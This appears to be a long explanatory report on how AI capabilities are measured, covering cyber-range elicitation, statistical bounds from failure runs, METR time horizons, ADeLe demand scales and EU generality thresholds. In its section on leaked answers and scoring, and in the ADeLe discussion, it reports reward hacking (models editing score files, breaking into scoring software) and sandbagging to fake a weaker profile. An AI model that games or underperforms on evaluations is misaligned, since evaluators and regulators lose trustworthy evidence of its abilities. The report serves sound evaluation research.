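A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long attack may exceed that limit. Some harnesses solve this with *compaction*, which shortens the earlier record while keeping the parts the model still needs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges with compaction, so a tester who left it out would have recorded failures that a better harness could have prevented.

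The token budget can matter just as much. When AISI raised the limit on one of its cyber ranges from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million. In such cases, OpenAI advises describing the score as performance under that harness and budget, and saying clearly that it is only a lower bound.

Zero Energy is an even clearer example. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, using a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run cost about $50, which works out to a little over 20 million tokens if the price per token was similar. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would probably have recorded all twelve runs as failures.

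A low token limit can also distort trends. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In February 2026, it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, for tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

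Testers can't always both give each model its best set-up and keep conditions equal across models. To support a claim about what one model can do, OpenAI recommends the strongest set-up a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, it recommends fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using the same harness or small group of harnesses throughout. METR follows the second approach. When it moved its tests to new software, it reran models to keep the scores comparable.

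OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex. OpenAI has a commercial interest in Codex, but following the request would tend to raise the measured capabilities of its models, so the request doesn't look like an attempt to make them seem safer.

The EU's code of practice requires "state-of-the-art" elicitation that matches the abilities of potential misusers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, checked what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models that were current in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and versions of the model that don't refuse, though OpenAI did not say which evaluations used each technique. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Those five may have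 made no effort at elicitation or may just not have reported it, but in either case their low scores can't support a claim that a model lacks a capability.

### What a run of failures can show

The upper bounds quoted so far for runs of failures come from the formula $(1-p)^n$, the chance that a model with success rate $p$ fails $n$ independent attempts in a row. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with such a run at 95 per cent confidence, set that chance equal to 5 per cent and solve for $p$:

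$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximate bound is slightly too high for small $n$, giving 30 per cent instead of 25.9 per cent for ten attempts. If the true rate were above the bound, $n$ straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Straight failures in the test | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts, if the true rate equals the bound |
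|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column matters most for safety, because an attacker needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker making 100 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, testers would need 5,840 attempts, about 58 times as many as the attacker. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, those attempts would cost nearly $1 million.

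A cheaper option is to report the expected cost per success, as OpenAI suggests, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If 100 attempts at $168 each all failed, the success rate is probably below 2.95 per cent, so an attacker with the same set-up should expect to spend at least about $5,700 per success. That might deter someone from breaking into a small shop, but not a bank.

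All these figures assume that the attempts are independent, the attacker faces the same kind of task, and the testers' elicitation was as good as the attacker's. Independence often fails when testers repeat one task. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

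Suppose a model always succeeds on 30 per cent of networks and always fails on the rest. It has a 70 per cent chance of failing all ten attempts on a randomly chosen network. If each attempt instead had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the chance of ten straight failures would be less than 3 per cent. Ten attempts on each of ten networks may therefore provide little more evidence about networks in general than one attempt on each. In the extreme case, where every attempt on a given network has the same result, the bound is 25.9 per cent rather than 2.95 per cent.

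Unequal elicitation is a worse problem because running more attempts doesn't fix it. If the budget per run is too small to finish the task, even a thousand runs would give almost no information about what an attacker with a larger budget could do with the model.

The same arithmetic limits claims of reliable success. At 95 per cent confidence, a model that succeeds in all twelve runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve runs, its failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22 per cent. These ranges are far apart, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference between the models.

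### How soon a "cannot" finding goes out of date

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved.

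The improvement from three to six could be luck. By Fisher's exact test, two equally capable versions would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18 per cent of the time. The Cooling Tower result doesn't have this problem, because one real success was enough to overturn the finding that no model could do it.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The prediction would have looked sound if AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol. But other tests already showed signs of a large jump in performance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

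Sol's failures are still good evidence about Sol with the tools and budget it had, but they never showed what the next model could do. AISI's general expectation was wrong the first time it tested a later model. A claim that a capability is absent should therefore name a model and a set-up. If the claim is about "current AI models", it should have an expiry date measured in months.

This matters even to people who don't use the newest models. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the most advanced ones by four to six months. He expects open models with cyber capabilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. People could run them without the safeguards and monitoring OpenAI applies to its own service. He told organisations to treat risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

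### METR's time horizons

A test that every new model passes can no longer show which model is better. METR's answer is to use tasks of very different lengths and ask how long they can get before a model starts to fail. Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeeded. Each model then gets six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to its results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

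$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model can work. Models usually take several times less time than people on the tasks they can complete.

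The horizon estimate is reliable only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the remaining tasks gave little evidence of where its ability ended. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

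METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original plot, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, and that in the update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

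The update also tested models on work that depends on judgement, and they did worse at it than at coding. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 12-hour horizon is therefore evidence about well-specified technical tasks with checkable answers, and a fair way to compare models on them, but it doesn't show that a model can do whatever a professional does in 12 hours.

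### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Some critics think even the narrower claim is too generous. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample. He also quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones: a program could score every task, no task involved working with anyone else, and few penalized mistakes. METR adds that its human times are probably too long, because its contractors lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. That would make the horizons too long as well.

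OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check, because it estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks on their own. In October 2026 they succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. By contrast, if $\beta$ were 1 in the formula above, a model with the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed at 80 per cent of three-hour tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

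Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the horizon charts are badly misleading about current capabilities. This seems too strong as a criticism of the measurement itself. OpenAI had to estimate task lengths and success rates, and its staff may not give agents a representative sample of their work. Its figures also show rapid progress, since the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23 per cent in March. But the figures do undermine claims about ordinary work that are based on a test horizon, and an auditor should make such claims only with evidence from that kind of work.

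Automatic scoring explains part of the gap. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of running a program to check it. SWE-bench, for example, is a popular set of programming tasks taken from real projects. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), people who maintain such projects rejected half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. The score was evidence that the models could write code that passes tests, but it would have misled a company that wanted code it could use.

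### Leaked answers and faulty scoring

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data or because it can find them online. Testers can check for this by writing new tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt from flaws that had become public in the previous three months. Leaked answers could explain some of the 61-point gap, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. To separate the two causes, the testers could give both versions to people or to a model trained before either set of flaws became public.

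OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks, and asking a model for details of a task before it starts to check whether it already knows them. METR runs its private tasks only with services that agree not to keep the data. A model was unlikely to know Zero Energy already, because AISI had only just built it and no solution existed that could leak.

Models can also get credit without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model might edit the file that records its score. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the raw results gave a horizon of about 13 hours, which fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is awkward to score in a cyber test because a model that breaks into the scoring software has shown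 some hacking ability, though not the ability the test was meant to measure. The auditor should count the run as a failure at the stated task and report the break-in separately.

Leaks and reward hacking produce successes without the ability, so they threaten presence claims. Most other faults hide an ability and threaten absence claims.

| Fault | Effect on the score | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|
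| Leaked answers | Raises it | Use private or new tasks; check whether the model already knows the details |
| Reward hacking | Raises it | Read the records of successful runs |
| Refusals | Lowers it | Count them; test a version without safeguards |
| Broken tasks, such as missing files or wrong answer keys | Usually lowers it, but may open a shortcut | Have a person complete the task; read the records of failed runs |
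| Weak harness or small budget | Lowers it | Improve the harness; raise the budget until the score levels off |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it | Look for signs that the model knew it was in a test and held back |

Several of these checks depend on someone reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. A METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR finds suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each one. AISI has released Transect, a tool to help evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. But nobody can read everything in a run that used 73 million tokens, so reviewers increasingly rely on software to choose the passages they read. Any cheating the software misses will still count toward the score.

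## Scoring a model on ability scales defined in advance

A pass rate depends on the tasks as well as the model, so adding harder questions lowers the score even though the model hasn't changed. METR's time horizons partly avoid this by placing every task on one scale, the time a person needs for it. But two tasks that each take a person three hours can require very different abilities, and a single scale can't show which abilities a model lacks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses eighteen scales, all defined before any model is tested. Each question gets a *demand level* on each scale, a rating of how much of that ability it requires. The set of rated questions is called ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

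### From rated questions to an ability score

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; applied sciences; formal sciences such as mathematics; everyday knowledge |
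| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales cover ways of making a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised it. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten easy additions have more volume than one and allow more slips, but they don't require better arithmetic. METR's curves also use the logarithm of human time, so a time horizon is roughly an ability score on the volume scale. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

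For each scale, the team wrote a *rubric*, a marking guide that describes levels from 0 to "5+" and gives three example questions per level. Fewer people should be able to answer questions at higher levels. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so one in 100 can at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

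These rates come from education statistics and the team's judgement, not from giving the questions to large samples of people. One of the paper's examples doesn't fit them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the "Sally-Anne" task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief, might rate 4 on the scale for modelling other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 would pass it, but most five-year-olds do.

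To rate the questions, the team gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with one rubric at a time. The model had to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings for ADeLe's 16,108 questions, which come from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. The questions range from chemistry and medical calculations to olympiad mathematics and law-school entrance exams.

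The team started with 21,996 questions and dropped more than a quarter of them, largely based on language models' assessments. GPT-4o flagged questions that seemed ambiguous or subjective, or whose answers in the benchmark's key seemed wrong. A researcher who checked 50 of the answers flagged as wrong agreed with GPT-4o on 32 per cent and was uncertain about 62 per cent. Some of the deleted questions may therefore have been sound ones that GPT-4o got wrong, and removing them would make the set slightly easier for similar models.

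The model under test then answers all the questions. To score it on natural science, for example, an auditor sorts the questions by their level on that scale and discards any that have a higher level on another scale, because a failure there might have nothing to do with science. The success rate at each level gives a point, and the auditor fits a logistic curve to the points:

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(a-d)}}$$

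Here $d$ is the demand level, $k$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $a$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. For an invented model with $a = 3.5$ and $k = 1.5$, the curve looks like this:

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 98% | 90% | 68% | 32% | 10% |

This model's ability score is 3.5, but the model fails about a third of the questions at level 3 and correctly answers about a third of those at level 4, so the score is not an upper bound on what it can do. Its success rate doesn't fall to 1 per cent until level 6.6, beyond the end of the rubric.

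Zhou and colleagues define the score as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, which is $\frac{1}{k}\ln(1+e^{ka})$, where $a$ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. They chose the area partly because it can't be negative. It is almost equal to $a$ when the curve starts near 100 per cent, but well above $a$ for a weak model with a shallow curve. For example, when $a = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, the area is 1.9.

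Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3 for natural science on the 3,785 questions that remained after the sorting, and answered 62 per cent of them correctly. If testers repeated the hardest ones 500 times, its average would drop below 40 per cent, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. The score also doesn't depend on how other models did, unlike the statistical factors that researchers extract from many models' results. But it is stable only if new questions are typical of their level. A batch of level 4 questions that were hard for a reason the rubrics don't cover would lower it.

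Zhou and colleagues go further and call these ratio scales, like length or weight, so that level 4 would be twice as demanding as level 2. They explain this by saying that doubling the level halves the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). Under that rule, positive log odds would stay positive and the success rate would never fall below 50 per cent, but their own logistic curve crosses 50 per cent at $a$. An auditor can treat a score of 4 as higher than a score of 2 on the same scale, but not as twice the ability.

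### How well GPT-4o's ratings match people's

The five people who checked GPT-4o's ratings were all authors of the study. They took 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, and three of them rated each question independently. They discussed the cases where their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. Their measure of agreement, $r_{WG}$, compares the variance of the ratings with the variance that random ratings would have:

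$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2_{\text{observed}}}{s^2_{\text{random}}}$$

A value of 1 means identical ratings, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before any discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 and was lowest for applied sciences, at 0.75.

This measure is lenient on a six-level scale. By the usual formula, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9, while two raters who are always one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an $r_{WG}$ of 0.83. The result therefore rules out large disagreements, but GPT-4o could still be off by one level quite often. That matters if each level represents a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. The human ratings are also least trustworthy for the hardest questions, because some were beyond the raters' expertise.

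### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which ones a model will get right. For each of 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, Zhou and colleagues trained an *assessor*, a separate program that uses only a question's 19 numbers to estimate the chance that the model will answer it correctly. They compared this assessor with two that use the question's text instead. One uses averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and the other is a small Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose.

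The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gives a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

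| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama sorts questions just as well as the assessor based on demand ratings, but it needed about 300 GPU hours for each model. The demand-based assessor needed four seconds on a CPU, once GPT-4o had rated the questions. It is more accurate on unfamiliar material, where an auditor most needs a forecast. Even so, its AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one question the model answered correctly and one it got wrong, the assessor ranks the wrong one as the more likely success about a quarter of the time.

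The advantage on new benchmarks also nearly disappears for OpenAI's o1, the model in the study most like today's. It was the strongest *reasoning model* tested, meaning a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For o1, the AUROC was 0.710 with demand ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned Llama, compared with 0.826 and 0.740 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think the main causes are too few very hard questions and too few benchmarks, which leave many combinations of demands uncovered.

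The supplement to the Nature version reports some simpler baselines. In one, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. That rating alone gave an AUROC of 0.699 on new benchmarks, so the eighteen rubrics and the unguessability figure together added only about 0.05. Two other lists of categories, Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and a scheme of six common uses for language models, both did worse than the difficulty rating.

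An auditor who wants a rough forecast could therefore get most of what they need by asking a language model one question. The stronger argument for the eighteen scales is that they help explain results. One civil service exam in the set is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but it also places considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a model that reasons well could still fail it. Several tests of reasoning about time have such a narrow range of demands that they could hardly separate a good model from a very good one. An auditor can collect this evidence about construct validity before running any model.

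The same is true of the *ability profile*, a model's full set of eighteen scores. Knowledge scores depended mostly on the model's size. Reasoning models did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better at modelling other minds, which was less predictable, but that finding is based on only about 300 questions.

### A proposal for the EU's definition

The AI Act leaves open how much "significant generality" and competence a general-purpose AI model needs. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring both with ADeLe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the editors state that it gives the authors' opinion, not the Commission's position. All four authors also worked on ADeLe, so their choice of method isn't an independent endorsement of it.

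They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence. It places general intelligence at the top, ten broad abilities below it, and more than 70 narrow ones below those. Earlier researchers had drawn on this theory and on work about AI to produce a list of 14 abilities:

- memory, planning and acting, and navigation;
- visual processing, auditory processing and sensorimotor interaction;
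- communication, modelling other minds, and emotion and self-control;
- metacognition, which includes judging one's own confidence;
- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

To reduce the work for developers, Burden and colleagues keep only the last four. They regard these as the minimum for a general-purpose model and accept that a different selection may be defensible. One could argue for including metacognition, because in the supplement to the ADeLe study, the scale for knowing what one knows was the most useful of the 19 numbers for predicting success. Leaving out planning and acting also means the proposal wouldn't directly measure much of what a model does as an agent.

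An evaluator would first decide exactly what to test, including any tools, and then exclude models that can't take instructions for varied tasks. This step would probably exclude a model that only transcribes and translates speech. Each remaining model would answer questions in a form it can handle, such as text or sound, and get a score in each domain. The evaluator would then combine the domain scores into one score for generality.

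Burden and colleagues want the domain scores to show how the model compares with people. They would recalibrate the levels so that one person in $10^l$ can answer a question at level $l$, for example one in 1,000 at level 3. This is ten times rarer than under the ADeLe team's rule of thumb, so the same level number could mean a different difficulty on each scale. Paid volunteers could supply the data for the easier levels. At level 5, testers would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer, so Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts. Testers would also have to choose a reference population, because a science question looks much easier if everyone in the sample has a science degree.

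The study proposes this comparison but doesn't carry it out. Its generality scores use the original ADeLe levels, so a score of 4.0 in its results doesn't establish how the model compares with people.

### Combining the domain scores

Suppose that domain scores run from 0 to 1, and a model needs a combined score of 0.6 to count as general-purpose. It scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.2 in the fourth. Burden and colleagues consider three kinds of average:

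| Average | Calculation | Result | Verdict | Lowest fourth score that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/4$ | 0.725 | Pass | 0 |
| Geometric mean | $(0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2)^{1/4}$ | 0.618 | Pass | 0.18 |
| Harmonic mean | $4/(1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.2)$ | 0.48 | Fail | 0.30 |

This model would pass under the arithmetic mean even if it had no ability in the fourth domain, which is hard to reconcile with "significant generality". The harmonic mean penalises a weak domain most heavily. Real ADeLe scores have no upper limit, so under the arithmetic mean a very high score in one domain could make up for almost any weakness elsewhere. The other two means depend on ratios between scores, which probably aren't meaningful on these scales.

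Another approach is to set a threshold for each domain and count the passes. The example model would pass if the rule required three of the four domains, and fail if it required all four. This approach lets readers see which domain the model failed.

Burden and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using the same 15 models as the ADeLe study. The three averages usually differed by less than 0.1. GPT-4o, for example, scored 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84. By their figures, eight of the 15 models would pass at a threshold of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, and the choice of average doesn't change which models pass at any of these thresholds. They conclude that the threshold matters much more than the formula, and that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

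That conclusion holds for the models they tested, which are all general language models with fairly even abilities and no serious weakness confined to one domain. As they acknowledge, the formula matters for models with uneven abilities, which are also the models whose legal status is most likely to be in doubt.

The number of passes required made more difference. For models near the threshold, requiring one more pass often changed the verdict. This part of the analysis counted six scores. Comprehension and reasoning each contributed two, so they had twice the influence of the other domains. The paper suggests three passes out of four as one possible rule.

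The paper leaves the choice of threshold to the authorities but describes 4.0 as a level that aligns well with regulatory expectations. It says this threshold would admit models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 and Llama-3.1-405B scores 3.73, so both would fall short.

A threshold of 4.0 also conflicts with Recital 98, one of the explanatory passages that guide the Act's interpretation. Under this recital, which the study quotes, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data with self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts). Probably all 15 models meet that standard, including OpenAI's old Babbage-002, which scores 0.57. Regulators could still decide that a measured score is better evidence than a parameter count, but doing so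 would narrow the definition.

### Whether human abilities suit machines

Psychologists drew up their lists of human abilities partly by observing which skills go together in people. Language models learn very differently, and their skills may not go together in the same way. Zhou and colleagues themselves point out that a model may solve college-level mathematics problems but fail at basic arithmetic. Such combinations are rare in people, which is why a person's score for quantitative reasoning is useful.

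They decided against building a list from the behaviour of machines because the population of models is arbitrary and keeps changing, so a list that suited this year's models might not suit next year's. They also want regulators and users to understand the categories. For their scales, they therefore drew on research into people, animals and AI, and left out human abilities they consider uninformative about machines, such as processing speed.

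These are good reasons to want a stable and readable list, but they don't show that models' abilities divide along the same lines. The evidence from prediction helps only a little, because overlapping ratings can predict success even if the boundaries between them are wrong. The ratings do overlap, with two correlations between scales above 0.8, both involving conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues reply that correlations depend on which benchmarks they chose, and that someone could write questions that separate the scales. They also tested Bloom's taxonomy and the list of common uses, both human inventions, but did not compare their own list with one derived from machine behaviour.

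A more direct check is whether models do worse as the demand on a scale rises. The supplement reports this for questions on which no other demand was higher. Success fell with demand on 17 of the 18 scales, which is fairly strong support for most of them. The exception was spatial and physical reasoning, and the relationship was weak for everyday knowledge, social sciences and modelling other minds. The benchmarks contained relatively few demanding questions on these four scales, and the authors attribute the poor results to this. That may be right, but auditors should be wary of scores on those scales until someone tests models on more such questions.

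### Relying on a model's ratings

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped select them, helped mark the answers, and was one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the most predictable of the 15, as we would expect if it rated questions as hard because it would get them wrong itself.

The supplement answers much of this objection. When Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, rate the questions instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, and the average AUROC on new benchmarks fell only from 0.747 to 0.739. GPT-4o's disagreements with the human raters were also almost uncorrelated with its failures on the questions. The choice of rater still matters somewhat, since a much smaller Llama model agreed less well with people and gave an AUROC of 0.714. This comparison would not reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 share.

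Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the published rubrics to decide which questions a capable model should fail, and so produce a believable profile of a weaker one. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence that the model performed as well as it could. Keeping the test questions secret would not prevent this kind of sandbagging, because the rubrics can be applied to any question.

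### The top level and the missing tools

The rubrics stop at level 5+, and ADeLe has very few good questions that hard. The strongest models in the study still answered many of them. The questions don't show where such a model's success rate falls to half, so its score depends on the shape of the fitted curve. If a model answers 80 per cent of the questions at level 5, its halfway point would be 5.9 with a steep curve ($k = 1.5$) and 7.8 with a shallow one ($k = 0.5$). The team also fixes the far end of every curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20, and this assumed point gets half of the total weight in the fit.

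In the Joint Research Centre study, o1 averaged 5.33, already above the top level. Models have improved greatly since then, so current models' scores would probably be mostly extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the questions now at 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, while keeping older scores comparable. The new scale would also need much harder questions. Human raters could do little to check these, because by the rule of thumb only one person in a million could answer a question at level 7.

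The questions are also all text, with answers that a language model can mark. None of the models had tools, and most could write no more than 2,000 tokens per answer. The reasoning models had a limit of about 16,000, and o1 ran at its lowest effort setting. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models could do with tools and more time.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps and invite others to write rubrics for images, robots and propensities. Burden and colleagues advise policymakers to specify which tools a model may use in a test of generality. For now, an auditor could use an ADeLe profile to compare two models' logical reasoning or to predict how well they will answer written questions. The auditor would still have to run the attack to find out whether either model can take over a company network.

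## Deriving capability measures from many models' scores

An ADeLe profile uses eighteen scales that people wrote before testing any model. Researchers can instead start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a few numbers per model that can reproduce most of it. If the models that do well at mathematics also do well at programming, a single number may summarise both columns. Such a number is called a *latent factor* because researchers infer it from the scores and can't observe it directly. Nobody has to decide beforehand how to divide machine abilities, so the method avoids the objection that human categories may not suit machines. But its results depend on which models and benchmarks are in the table.

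### How principal component analysis works

The most common tool is *principal component analysis* (PCA). Imagine a chart with a dot for each model, placed according to its scores on two benchmarks. If the scores rise together, the dots form a long, narrow cloud, and a model's position along the cloud tells us almost as much as its two scores. PCA finds the direction of greatest spread for any number of benchmarks. It gives model $m$ the score

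$$G_m = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{x_{mi} - \bar{x}_i}{s_i}$$

Here $x_{mi}$ is model $m$'s result on benchmark $i$, and $\bar{x}_i$ and $s_i$ are the average and standard deviation of all the models' results on it. The fraction is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below average. PCA sets the weights $w_i$ to spread the models' scores out as much as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The resulting weighted sum is the first component. Each later component is the weighted sum with the greatest spread among those uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

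Researchers usually report the share of total variance that each component explains. If $K$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, the first component's share is $(1 + (K-1)r)/K$. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81 per cent for that correlation, and the actual share was 79.4 per cent. A large first component therefore shows little more than that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

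A large first component shows that models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, but not why. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Either would produce a large first component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists have a similar dispute about the general factor in human intelligence tests. They agree that people's scores on different tests rise together, but not that a single mental capacity causes this.

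PCA finds components even in random numbers. Researchers guard against this with *parallel analysis*, which keeps only components larger than those from random tables of the same shape. Many prefer *factor analysis*, a related method that, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, separates the variance a benchmark shares with others from the variance specific to it. With either method, researchers choose a name for each component or factor after seeing which benchmarks have the largest weights on it.

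Both methods describe only the differences between the models in the table. If every model or no model could write a convincing phishing email, that ability would not show up in any component.

### How many factors researchers have found

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later, Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in a much larger set of models.

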